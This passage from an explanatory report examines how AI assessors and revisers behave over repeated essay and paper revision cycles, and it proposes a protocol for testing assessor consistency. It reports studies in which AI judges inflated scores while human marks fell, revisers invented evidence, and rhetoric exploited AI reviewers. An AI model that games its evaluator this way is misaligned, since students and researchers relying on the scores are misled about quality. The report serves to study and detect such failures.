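which is lower than p whenever p is greater than g / (g + h). If a reviser fixes 30% of what is wrong and spoils 10% of what is right, the limit is 75%. A draft that is 60% right improves to 66%, but one that is 90% right falls to 84%. The reviser is three times as likely to fix a fault as to create one, and it still makes the better draft worse, because that draft has so little left to fix.

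If the reviser fixed faults and spoiled good points at constant rates, the draft would settle at 75%. It would keep getting worse only if the reviser fixed fewer faults or spoiled more good points as the rounds went on.

### How much of this applies to essays?

The success rates in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* don't apply to essays. Its feedback was always correct and complete, the target never changed, and each run stopped at the first success. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't cover subjective goals. A comment such as "develop the counter-argument" gives a direction but no amount, so nobody can calculate whether adding 150 words was too much. Over-correction and under-correction probably happen in essays too, but they are much harder to detect.

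Contextual drag should apply in part, because a language model needs the draft in its prompt to revise an essay. It may keep a weak argument while rewriting every sentence. But most essay drafts are partly good, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally helped. The calculation with p, g and h applies more directly, since any reviser who sometimes spoils good passages will damage a strong essay more than a weak one.

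The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 make it less likely that a score falls because the model failed to make the suggested change. If models this capable nearly always meet demands that a computer can check, they can usually make the change that a clear comment asks for. When one of them revises an essay and the score falls, the cause is more likely to be a wrong or vague suggestion, a conflict between criteria, the marking, or damage to something the comment did not mention.

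Results from the older Llama 3.1 70B offer a little evidence on that last possibility. It met the exact-length demands in 88% of cases. The figure was 85% when Jiang and colleagues also required the text to keep all the names and other entities from the draft, so the model rarely hit the target by discarding them. It dropped to 42% when they required instead that an automated measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences had not risen. Any rise counted, however small, so random variation in the measure could account for much of that drop. The researchers reported these extra checks for only two models, neither among the strongest, so it remains unknown whether GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions made the texts worse in ways the feedback did not cover.

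## If the score settles or keeps rising, has the work improved?

A score that settles or keeps rising doesn't necessarily mean the work has improved. The score can settle because the text has stopped changing, whether or not the text is good, and it can rise because the revisions suit the assessor better than they suit readers. When experts compared research papers before and after AI revision without knowing which was which, they usually preferred the revised version. But in an experiment with application essays, readers' marks fell in the last round while the AI assessor's marks stayed high.

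### Rewriting without an assessor settles quickly

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times, each time starting from its previous version. They measured how much each round changed the text with

Δ_t = EditDistance(V_t, V_(t+1)) / max(|V_t|, |V_(t+1)|)

where V_t is version t and |V_t| is its length. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next. An abstract counted as approximately stable when, for two rounds in a row, Δ was below 0.02 and the word count changed by less than 3%. It reached an exact fixed point when a round returned it unchanged.

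| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Became approximately stable | 100% | 100% |
| Average time to approximate stability | 2.4 rounds | 1.4 rounds |
| Reached an exact fixed point | 94% | 100% |
| Average time to an exact fixed point | 4.7 rounds | 2.6 rounds |
| Did not change in the tenth round | 56% | 92% |

An abstract that came back unchanged in one round sometimes changed in a later one. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but 44% changed in the tenth round, which means that many had started changing again. A few did so even at temperature 0.

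At the default temperature, the average change closely followed the curve

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first round (t = 0) changes about 6.6% of the text and the fourth about 1.1%. The last term is a floor of 0.7%, which represents small edits that continue indefinitely. The fit is very good (R² = 0.99), but a curve with three adjustable constants will fit most sets of ten smoothly falling averages.

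The text settles because little in this loop causes further changes. GPT-5.5 received the same instruction every time, which was to preserve the meaning, leave good sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. The loop also had no assessor looking for new faults, whereas in a revision cycle each set of comments gives the reviser a new reason to change something.

A different instruction can prevent the text from settling even without an assessor. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked older models, including GPT-4o, to paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The text ended up alternating between two forms, so each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. A request to paraphrase discourages the model from returning the same words, but the text also alternated when the request was to polish it. GPT-5.5's stability may therefore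 depend on the instruction to leave good sentences alone, on the newer model, or on both.

To test whether the abstracts had improved, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth revision every time. The average conciseness score rose from 3.9 out of 5 for the original to 4.2 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth. The first revision produced less than a third of that gain, which is odd because it made most of the edits. A few late edits may have mattered a lot, or Gemini may have detected which version came last and scored it higher for that reason.

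The result is encouraging, but it is based on ten short texts and an AI judge. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would have been a stronger test.

### When readers' marks fell and the assessor's did not

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, did use human markers. They started with 23 personal essays for university applications. One copy of a language model judged each essay against a rubric, giving comments and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy revised it. They repeated this for five rounds, using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for both roles.

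Three people from a team of 23 with backgrounds in the humanities then marked each version against the same rubric. The marking was blind, since nobody marked two versions of the same essay from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar scores. After the revisions, the judge's scores were much higher than the human marks. In the last round, the human marks fell while the judge's scores stayed high, a clear case of score inflation. The judge's scores and the human marks rose together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human marks levelled off after the first revision or fell towards the end.

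The inflation depended on what the judge was given. When GPT-3.5 marked each essay separately, without the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human marks. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds they gave each copy of the model. The gap between the judge's scores and the human marks was clear when both copies had the same number of rounds, and larger with three rounds than with one. When one copy had more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays the test could easily have missed a real gap.

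The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. A student creates much the same conditions by asking for the marking and the rewriting in a single chat, but not by revising the work themselves, because they don't share the model's tendencies.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less. They were still higher than the human marks, but the human marks rose in the later rounds too.

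One of the published GPT-3.5 runs also shows that a settled text hasn't necessarily improved. A student had written about leading a school choral speaking team and ended with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The second revision added a moral after the joke, about "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9 and suggested no more changes.

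The next revision left the essay unchanged. The judge's comments had stopped by then, but this time it lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, and its feedback included a new request for more about how the student had built trust.

### Do newer assessors inflate scores too?

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with current models and human markers. The closest recent study is Alexander (2026), *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models each wrote data science projects, consisting of code and a short paper, and graded projects by all seven. In each of 147 runs, a project went through two revisions with comments from the same grader.

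The average score rose from 59% to 76%, but 30 projects scored below their first submission at some point and 16 ended below it. About half of the score changes after the second revision were no larger than the differences seen when the same grader re-marked an unchanged project.

Alexander also had the other models grade every final project. On average, a model scored its own project about 9 points higher than the others did. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own 37 points higher and Gemini 3.8 Flash 23 points higher, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored theirs 7 and 3 points lower. Part of this variation comes from how strictly each model grades in general, since the models that gave their own projects high scores also gave high scores to the others. Still, the pattern fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the stronger model inflated its scores less.

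Unlike essays, these projects can be checked without relying on a grader's taste, because their code must run and produce the paper. Over the two revisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's projects gained 11 points on average, but the number that ran fell from 17 to 12 out of 21.

Across all seven writers, 79% of projects ran after two revisions with feedback, compared with 80% after two revisions without it. Revisions with feedback repaired more of the broken projects but also broke more of the working ones.

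Feedback still helped overall. Graders other than the writer gave the final projects an average of 73% with feedback and 65% without. Most of the benefit went to weaker writers, and for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol the difference was only one point.

A score may also stay stable when a revision introduces new faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in one high-scoring project. Only replacing the real data with simulated data changed the score substantially. A student could introduce a fault as serious as the other six while revising and see almost no change in the mark.

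#### How much of a rise is chance?

Counting the pieces of work whose scores rose can make revision look more effective than it was. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, put 984 research papers through ten rounds of review and editing, with Qwen3.6-35B in both roles. They also had it mark the unedited papers again:

| | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
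| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Any edits, including made-up evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

After ten rounds of cosmetic edits, 36% of papers scored higher, but 27% of papers would probably have done so without any edits. More than a fifth scored lower. Allowing the model to invent evidence did not help, perhaps because it rarely did so or because its changes made the papers inconsistent. No person marked the edited papers, so the extra nine percentage points could reflect clearer writing, score inflation or both.

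An independent assessor can rule out one explanation for a higher score, that the reviser has only learned what raises one particular assessor's scores. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI system revised rejected papers in response to reviews. An AI reviewer that had not guided the revisions also gave the later versions higher scores.

The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, but only 2 of 18 in its ideas. The score of a paper revised this way could rise and then settle while its central idea stayed as weak as before.

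A gap between score and quality is easiest to see when there is an answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training a small model on school maths problems, using its own judgement of its answers as the reward. In one run, the share of answers it judged correct rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 24%. The share judged correct rose in three of the five runs. Training changes the model itself and exploits the judge's weaknesses far more persistently than a few revisions of an essay would, so this result shows that a score can rise without improvement, but not how often that happens.

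### When readers agreed that the work was better

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises research papers to raise a predicted score. The system first searched for marking criteria that would predict how often a paper is cited. A language model then rewrote papers to score higher on those criteria, in up to 120 rounds. It could change the text but not the tables of results.

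With OpenAI's o3, the predicted score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers, 2.98 for clear rejections and 1.67 for clear acceptances. A rise was almost guaranteed, because the system always continued from the version with the best score. A better test of improvement is whether people preferred the results.

The researchers therefore showed the original and revised versions of 364 papers to people who had or were studying for a relevant doctorate. Three people compared each pair without knowing which version was which. A majority preferred the revised version for 287 papers (79%). Of the individual judgements, 74% favoured the revision. The published confidence interval of 70.1% to 79.0% fits this lower figure better.

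So the predicted score was a useful guide on average, but a higher score did not prove that any one paper had improved. For the other 77 papers, most readers preferred the original, even though the system had chosen the revision for its high score.

The readers also judged mainly how the papers were written. Zhao and colleagues say that the AI feedback focused on surface features such as style, and they can't rule out that the rewriting introduced small inaccuracies. A reader comparing two long papers could easily prefer the smoother version without noticing that it now described a method wrongly.

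People and AI judges also agree to some extent on creative writing. *LLM Review* (2026) describes a system in which several models give each other feedback on their writing. The AI judge's scores were almost the same as people's on average, and it gave most qualities their highest scores after three rounds. However, the average human ratings all lay between 3.94 and 4.02, so an AI judge that rated nearly everything at about 4 would have matched them too.

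### What revision does to meaning and voice

An essay can also gain marks while moving away from what its writer meant. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their first drafts after a human expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

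The researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. By this measure, the students' revisions made small changes in varied directions. The models' revisions made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits or only grammar corrections. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31–56% and raised the share of adjectives by 40–87%. The students typically changed the share of any type of word by less than 5%.

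Such numbers reflect style as well as meaning, so a change in them does not prove that the argument changed, but some of the published examples show that it did. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It removed the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion, even though the conclusion no longer followed.

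Newer models also pull writing towards a common style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. The rewritten stories had fewer contractions, fewer first-person pronouns and longer words.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift by 32%. The rewrites also contained fewer causal words, such as "because", and more abstract summary. These changes weaken the voice of a personal story, and in an argumentative essay they could also weaken the reasoning.

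Both studies looked at single revisions. If each round changes the text in the same way, the loss could grow over several rounds, although Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it would soon grow more slowly if the model were told to leave good sentences alone.

Restoring a lost voice by hand appears to be difficult. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people edited AI-written text to match their own style. The edited text resembled their own unaided writing more than other people's, but it resembled the AI text that other participants had edited even more.

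Writers may notice the loss and accept it. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 adults to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but were about as satisfied. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so some of these differences may come from the people rather than the AI.

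### When a lower score accompanies better work

The equation for the change in score shows how the score and quality can move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI revision replaces a student's plain, accurate paragraph with a more impressive but vaguer one. Quality falls by 2 points, the assessor's bias towards the new style adds 5, and the score rises by 3. If the student then restores the original paragraph, quality rises by 2 points but the score falls by 3, so the student would think that restoring it was a mistake.

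More careful wording could lower the score. For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 machine learning papers, changing one aspect of the presentation at a time while keeping the science the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers. Describing novelty more cautiously lowered the overall score by 0.35 points on average, while giving more emphasis to favourable results raised it by 0.29.

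Greater caution doesn't improve every paper, and some of the originals may already have been cautious enough. But a writer who corrected an overclaim would probably have lost marks with these reviewers, and could have regained them by exaggerating again. The rewriting models may also have changed the science slightly, since automatic checks covered details such as citations and equations but not the meaning of every sentence.

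AI reviewers may also give less credit for clarity than people do. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 9,000 human-written and 9,000 AI-written reviews of conference papers, and found that the human reviewers were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness. If the scores follow the same priorities, a revision that only makes the work easier to understand would raise a human marker's score more than an AI's. Random variation in the AI's marking could turn its small gain into a fall.

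A persistently low score doesn't mean that the work is poor, either. In Li and colleagues' simulation of academic publishing, some papers criticising AI kept scoring low even though a real conference had accepted them. If a student writing a similar critique judged each draft by the AI score alone, the easiest way to raise the score might be to criticise less.

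## How can one test whether an assessor's feedback is consistent across revisions?

A teacher or developer can test an assessor by giving it several versions of the same essays, each changed from the original in one known way, and comparing the scores and comments. A single drop in score has too many possible causes to interpret by itself. No published study seems to make all of the comparisons below, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

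### Six versions to mark

| Version | Compare its marks with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The unchanged draft, marked again | Its own earlier marks | Marking noise |
| 2. A copy with harmless edits | Version 1 | The assessor reacts to wording that should not matter |
| 3. A draft that follows the advice | Version 4 | The effect of the advice |
| 4. A draft revised for the same time without advice | Version 1 | The effect of revising in itself |
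| 5. A copy with a planted fault | Versions 1 and 2 | Whether the assessor detects a real decline |
| 6. The original, restored after several cycles | The first marks of version 1 | A change in the assessor, or an effect of the chat history |

The test then runs as follows:

1. Collect essays of varied quality on one assignment. Write down the measures and thresholds before seeing any results.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, rubric and temperature.
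3. Have the assessor mark each original five times in separate requests, and keep one set of comments as the advice.
4. Make the harmless and faulty copies, and have a person check them.
5. Assign students at random to revise with the advice or without it, for the same length of time. Students without advice keep the rubric but see no score.
6. Continue the advised revisions for several cycles, then restore the originals.
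7. Shuffle all the versions together and have the assessor mark each one five times, with no draft numbers, earlier scores or earlier comments in the prompt.
8. Give the originals and revisions to blind human markers and to a second AI assessor.

If all 60 essays have all six versions, step 7 takes 1,800 requests, which a short program can send. A student who has revised a draft once can't revise it afresh, so versions 3 and 4 will come from different students unless a language model does the revising. A model can revise each draft both ways, which makes the comparison more precise but is weaker evidence about students.

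### Keeping the assessor the same

The tester should use a dated version of the model where one exists, since a provider can point an undated name to a different version. Even a dated version may not be enough. Sunkavalli had all twelve models re-mark a fixed set of 12 essays at the start, during and at the end of data collection, and found that the provider had withdrawn one model partway through. Comparing marks on 20 essays before and after a change of version detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

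Shuffling the texts before marking protects against unnoticed changes in the assessor. If a teacher has all the originals marked on Monday and all the revisions on Friday, the effect of a model update on Wednesday will look like an effect of revising. If the texts are marked in random order, the update affects every version about equally.

The best evidence for hiding the history comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions: with no history, with a note that the text was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text.

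Adding a history of invented earlier scores lowered the average score given by seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.71 points less, equivalent to 14 points out of 100, and GPT-4.1 gave 0.41 less. Telling the model to disregard the history did not reduce the effect. Because every invented score was below 4, the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one.

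A student who revises in a single chat leaves this kind of history in the prompt. The tester can measure its effect by submitting the restored original both in a new session and in the student's old chat. Suppose the original first averaged 72, and after four cycles it averages 72 in a new session but 66 in the old chat. Then the assessor has not changed, and the history accounts for the six-point difference. If both averages were 66, the model or its settings would have changed.

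### Harmless edits and planted faults

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the rubric. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 short answers from a test of skills such as teamwork, then had a GPT-5-based system score them again. Corrupting up to 30% of the characters hardly changed the average score, which was correct because the test does not assess spelling. The same corruption would be a serious fault in an essay whose rubric includes spelling. Switching between British and American spelling, or changing the layout, is a safer edit.

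Padding can also lower the score. When Walsh and Ivan pasted a second copy of each answer after the first, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 out of 5, which seems fair. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average.

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) uses an equivalence test to check whether harmless edits have no effect. The tester chooses a margin in advance, such as one point either way, and accepts "no change" only if the data rule out a larger average change. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small test may miss a real difference.

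Planted faults should vary in size and kind, because an assessor that detects only blatant ones may miss the damage that an ordinary revision does. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports tests with more than 350 errors, graded from subtle to blatant, inserted into astrophysics and machine learning papers. The strongest reviewing systems detected 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest detected fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

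Some of the faults should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions of information. A student who follows advice to cut may delete something essential, so the test should include a copy that lacks, for example, the evidence for its main claim. Litvak did not count false alarms, which the harmless copies would reveal.

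The tester should record separately whether the assessor's comments identify a fault and whether its score drops because of it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made 540 copies of 133 papers with harmless edits and 391 copies with faults that broke the paper's logic, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim. For every automatic reviewer they tested, the faults changed the score, tone and focus of the reviews no more than the harmless edits did. The models are now old, but the comparison still matters because, without the harmless copies, a tester could mistake a change in the review caused by new wording for detection of the fault.

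Dycke and Gurevych also checked that their test could detect a real difference. They simulated a reviewer that mentioned each planted fault and lowered the score, and the analysis clearly detected the change. A teacher can do the same in a spreadsheet by subtracting five points from the faulty copies' scores and checking that the calculation detects the drop.

An assessor's verdict sometimes changes in the wrong direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 493 pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. A small model from 2024 judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed the verdicts in 17.8%. The tester should count all three outcomes separately, because an average would hide the reversals.

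### Why revise without advice?

A student who spends another half hour on an essay may improve or spoil it even without comments. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows how much this matters. Language models revised their own answers, either using a judge's feedback or after an instruction simply to revise. A program or an answer key determined whether the answer had improved, so a revision could not score higher merely for following the judge's advice.

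One set of tasks had 1,664 checkable requirements, such as including certain keywords. The answers met 84% of them at first:

| What the reviser received | Requirements fixed | Requirements broken | Met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to revise | 98 | 56 | 87% |
| Feedback from a judge that could not see the task | 90 | 331 | 70% |

Revising with the poor feedback fixed almost as many requirements as revising with no feedback, but broke about six times as many. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly criticised 185. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. Counting these two groups separately would also help with essays, because it distinguishes bad advice from careless revising. On a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

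Hiding the whole task from the judge is extreme, so Kumar and colleagues also showed it the user's request with the specific requirements removed. Revisions based on its feedback still broke 66 requirements and fixed 28 on the smaller set. A student who gives a chatbot the essay question but not the rubric creates a similar situation.

On arithmetic problems, asking the models to revise without feedback did the most harm. They turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. With feedback from a judge that could see the problem, accuracy fell only to 86%. A test that omitted the no-feedback condition would have suggested that feedback did slight harm, when revising without it was far worse. The result also depends on the judge, since feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved accuracy when it could see the problem.

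### Five measures

Let s̄ be the average of an assessor's m marks for one draft, and n the number of essays.

**Share of falls beyond noise.** Count the essays whose average mark dropped by more than chance would usually explain:

F = (number of essays with s̄_after − s̄_before < −1.645 σ√(2/m)) / n

The square root extends the earlier noise formula to averages of m marks. With the factor 1.645, an essay whose expected mark has not changed would cross the threshold 5% of the time. The value of σ comes from the repeated marks of the originals.

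**Contradiction rate.** From the second draft onwards, divide the comments that ask the writer to undo a change requested earlier by all the comments:

C = contradictory comments / all comments

**Rate of return to earlier wording.** Divide each draft into sentences and the gaps between them. Then

R = places that returned to an older form / places that changed

where an older form means one from before the previous draft. If a student adds two sentences and later deletes them, the gap has returned to its older form. Jiang and colleagues counted only drafts identical to an earlier one, which is too strict for essays. Near matches should count as well, using a small edit distance as the limit.

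**New comments per cycle.** For draft t,

N_t = comments on draft t that match no comment on an earlier draft / n

It helps to count new comments on sentences that haven't changed since the first draft separately, because the assessor could have made those comments earlier. New comments on sentences the student has just written are expected.

Some of these late comments will arise by chance. Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the same paper before and after harmless edits, dividing the number of points that appeared in both reviews by the number that appeared in either. The result ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, depending on the reviewer. If each review made ten points, about four to seven would be the same, so three to six would look new although nothing important had changed. The tester should therefore have the assessor read the unchanged draft again and subtract the number of new comments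 it makes from the count of late comments.

The number of major comments may be a poor measure of how close a draft is to being finished. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), the share of comments that the AI marked as major weaknesses fell only from 43% to 39% in one improving project and from 41% to 38% in another.

**Gap between the AI and human change.** If h̄ is the average blind human mark,

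G = average of [(s̄_after − s̄_before) − (h̄_after − h̄_before)]

A positive G indicates score inflation, and a negative G means the assessor gives less credit for the revisions than people do. If the assessor is equally generous to every draft, that generosity cancels out of G. Bunching marks in the middle of the scale still affects G, so the tester should first use the original drafts to convert the assessor's marks and the human marks to a common scale.

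### When do two comments contradict each other?

Coders need a rule that two people can apply in the same way. They can ask whether a single revision could satisfy both an earlier and a later comment. "Add evidence to paragraph two" and "use a stronger source in paragraph two" are compatible, because one good source would satisfy both. "Add evidence to paragraph two" and "paragraph two has too many examples, so cut it to one" may conflict, depending on how the student revised. The second comment reverses the first if the student had one example and added another, but it corrects an excess if the student added five.

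Coders therefore need to see the passage before and after the change as well as the comments. They should not see the scores or know which version they are reading. For each pair of comments about the same passage or feature, they choose one of three codes:

- **Reversal:** the later comment asks the writer to undo the earlier change, wholly or partly.
- **Refinement:** it asks for the same change to be done better, or corrects an excess.
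- **Unrelated:** a writer could act on either comment without affecting the other.

Only reversals count towards C. The coders should also record, as Li and colleagues did in their simulation of academic publishing, whether the student followed the earlier comment.

The test should include pairs of comments from two readings of the same unchanged draft. If the assessor suggests more detail in one reading and less in the other, revision did not cause the conflict. If 6% of these pairs conflict, compared with 8% of pairs from successive drafts, then most of the contradictions between drafts come from the assessor's general inconsistency.

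Two coders should work independently on the same sample. Raw agreement can mislead, because contradictions are rare and two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, both coders find a reversal in 14, only the first finds one in 6, only the second in 8, and neither in 172. They agree on 93%. The first coder says "reversal" 10% of the time and the second 11%, so p_e is 0.10 × 0.11 + 0.90 × 0.89, or 0.812. Kappa is then 0.63, much less impressive than 93%. If it comes out below about 0.6, the coders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule and code a new sample.

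Planted faults need the same check. In Dycke and Gurevych's study, experts judged that 90% of the faulty edits had damaged the paper's reasoning. But the experts' agreement with each other on that question was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, 60 students revise their essays using an assessor's advice. The assessor marks each draft five times, and repeated marks of the same draft have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two drafts' average marks then has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.90 points. A fall counts if it exceeds 1.645 times that, or about 3.1 points. With only one mark per draft, the threshold would be about 7 points, and the test would miss most real falls.

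If no revision changed the expected mark, the test would still flag 5% of the essays by chance, or about three. It flags 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more flags less than once in 20,000 tests, so at least some of the falls are real. About three may still be luck, and these marks don't show which. Marking each draft of those 12 essays five more times would help, because a fall that came from luck will usually shrink or disappear.

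The other versions narrow down the cause. Suppose the scores of four of the 60 harmless copies also fell by more than 3.1 points. Four is close to the three expected, so rewording alone does not explain the 12 drops. If 11 had fallen that far, the assessor's sensitivity to wording would explain nearly all of the 12.

Suppose also that four of 60 essays scored lower after revision without advice. The gap between 12 and four suggests that the advice contributed to the lower scores, but if the advice made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. A teacher who needed a firm answer would have to test more essays.

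#### If the human marks rose

Three blind markers now mark each draft of the 12 essays, and no one marks both drafts of the same essay. If different people's marks for the same draft have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average change in the human marks over the 12 essays has a standard error of 5 × √(2/3) / √12, or about 1.2 points.

The human marks rise by 4 points on average, while the assessor's marks fall by 5. The rise in human marks is more than three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Regression to the mean can't explain it either, because the essays were selected by their AI marks, and the human markers' errors are separate from the assessor's.

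The revisions therefore improved the essays as a group, and the scores fell mainly because of how the assessor marked them. In the equation for the change in score, q rose by about 4 points and b fell by about 9. The assessor's comments led students to make changes that readers valued but the assessor marked down. The developer should look for a feature the 12 revisions share, such as greater length or more cautious claims, and test it with a new set of edited copies. A student in this group would usually be wrong to go back to the old draft, although three human marks per draft are too few to be sure about any one essay.

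If the second assessor's marks also rose, the first assessor has a peculiarity of its own. If they fell, the two AI systems may share a bias that people don't have.

If the human marks had fallen, the essays would probably have got worse, and the coders' records could help identify the cause. The advice is the more likely cause if the students did what the comments asked, and the students' revising is more likely if they misunderstood the comments or damaged other passages. If the human marks had barely changed, the question would remain open, because with this standard error the true change could be two points in either direction.

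### Do assessors reward revisions that follow their own advice?

Published results differ. Vats and colleagues ran one of the closest tests to this protocol, using 30 research papers and five rounds of revision. They gave their AI reviewer only the current version of each paper, without earlier drafts or scores. In a control condition, the reviser received the same general instruction each round to review its own work, instead of the reviewer's advice. Papers improved substantially more with the advice than without it, as measured by the AI reviewer's own scores.

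The guiding reviewer's scores rose by 1.16 points out of 10, and scores from a second AI reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, rose by 0.65. Both gains are measured from each paper's original version to its best-scoring revision, so luck inflates them. With scoring noise of 0.4 points, luck could add almost half a point. The second reviewer did not score the control papers, so we can't tell from its scores whether the advice worked better than unguided revision.

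In part of their study of rhetoric in machine learning papers, Li and colleagues had the two rewriting models revise each paper a second time, either with a review of the first rewrite or without one. They found no benefit from the review. Averaged over the five AI reviewers and two marking prompts, the papers revised with a review scored 0.04 points lower than those revised without one.

One combination in that experiment tests this directly, because GPT-5.5 wrote the review, made the revision and gave the score. Its advice did not raise the score it gave. With the standard prompt, it scored the advised version 0.03 points below the unadvised one, and with a stricter prompt the difference was 0.13.

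The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that their revisers could change different things. The system that Vats and colleagues built could run new experiments when a reviewer asked for more evidence, while the models in the other study could only reword papers. An essay writer is somewhere in between, able to find a new source or rethink an argument but not to change the assigned topic.

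Li and colleagues' results also show why a test should mark the unchanged draft again. Papers with low first scores tended to rise and those with high first scores tended to fall, even when the rewriting was meant to do the opposite. The team collected about 42,400 reviews of 4,200 manuscripts from five reviewers using two prompts, or roughly one review for each combination of manuscript, reviewer and prompt. With a single mark for each original, regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern.

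The designs differ mainly in what they compare and who decides whether the work has improved:

| Study | Comparison | Who or what scored the result | What an essay test would need to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Feedback against an instruction to revise | A program or answer key | Work without a single right answer |
| Vats and colleagues | Feedback against a fixed instruction | The guiding reviewer, and a second AI reviewer for one condition | Second-reviewer marks for the control, and blind human marks |
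| Li and colleagues, on rhetoric | A second rewrite with or without a review | Five AI reviewers | Repeated marks and human marks for the rewrites |
| *FeedEval* | Better feedback against worse | A separate scoring model and human experts | Revision without feedback |
| Dycke and Gurevych | Harmless edits against planted faults | The reviewers under test | Revisions that follow the advice |

*FeedEval* has the strongest human check of the five, but its experiment included no essays revised without comments, so it can show only that better comments led to better revisions.

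Alexander's study of data science projects combined more of these comparisons than any of the other studies. It included repeated marking, revision without feedback, planted faults and other graders, but not blind human markers.

There is much less evidence from real students. In *The Brand War*, re-marking the earlier attempts with GPT-4.1 would have shown whether marking noise could explain the small drops in score between attempts.

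## Which changes make the cycle more stable, and when should a writer stop?

The simplest protection against a falling score is to keep every draft and replace the current one only if the new one is better. Other changes make the marks steadier or the comments more useful, but each deals with only some of the causes. Few researchers have tested these changes on people who revise the same work repeatedly, so much of the evidence comes from single assessments, language models revising their own answers, or arithmetic.

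| Change | Cause it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average several marks | Marking noise | One request per extra mark |
| Fix the model version and rubric | Shifts in strictness between drafts | Improved versions have to wait |
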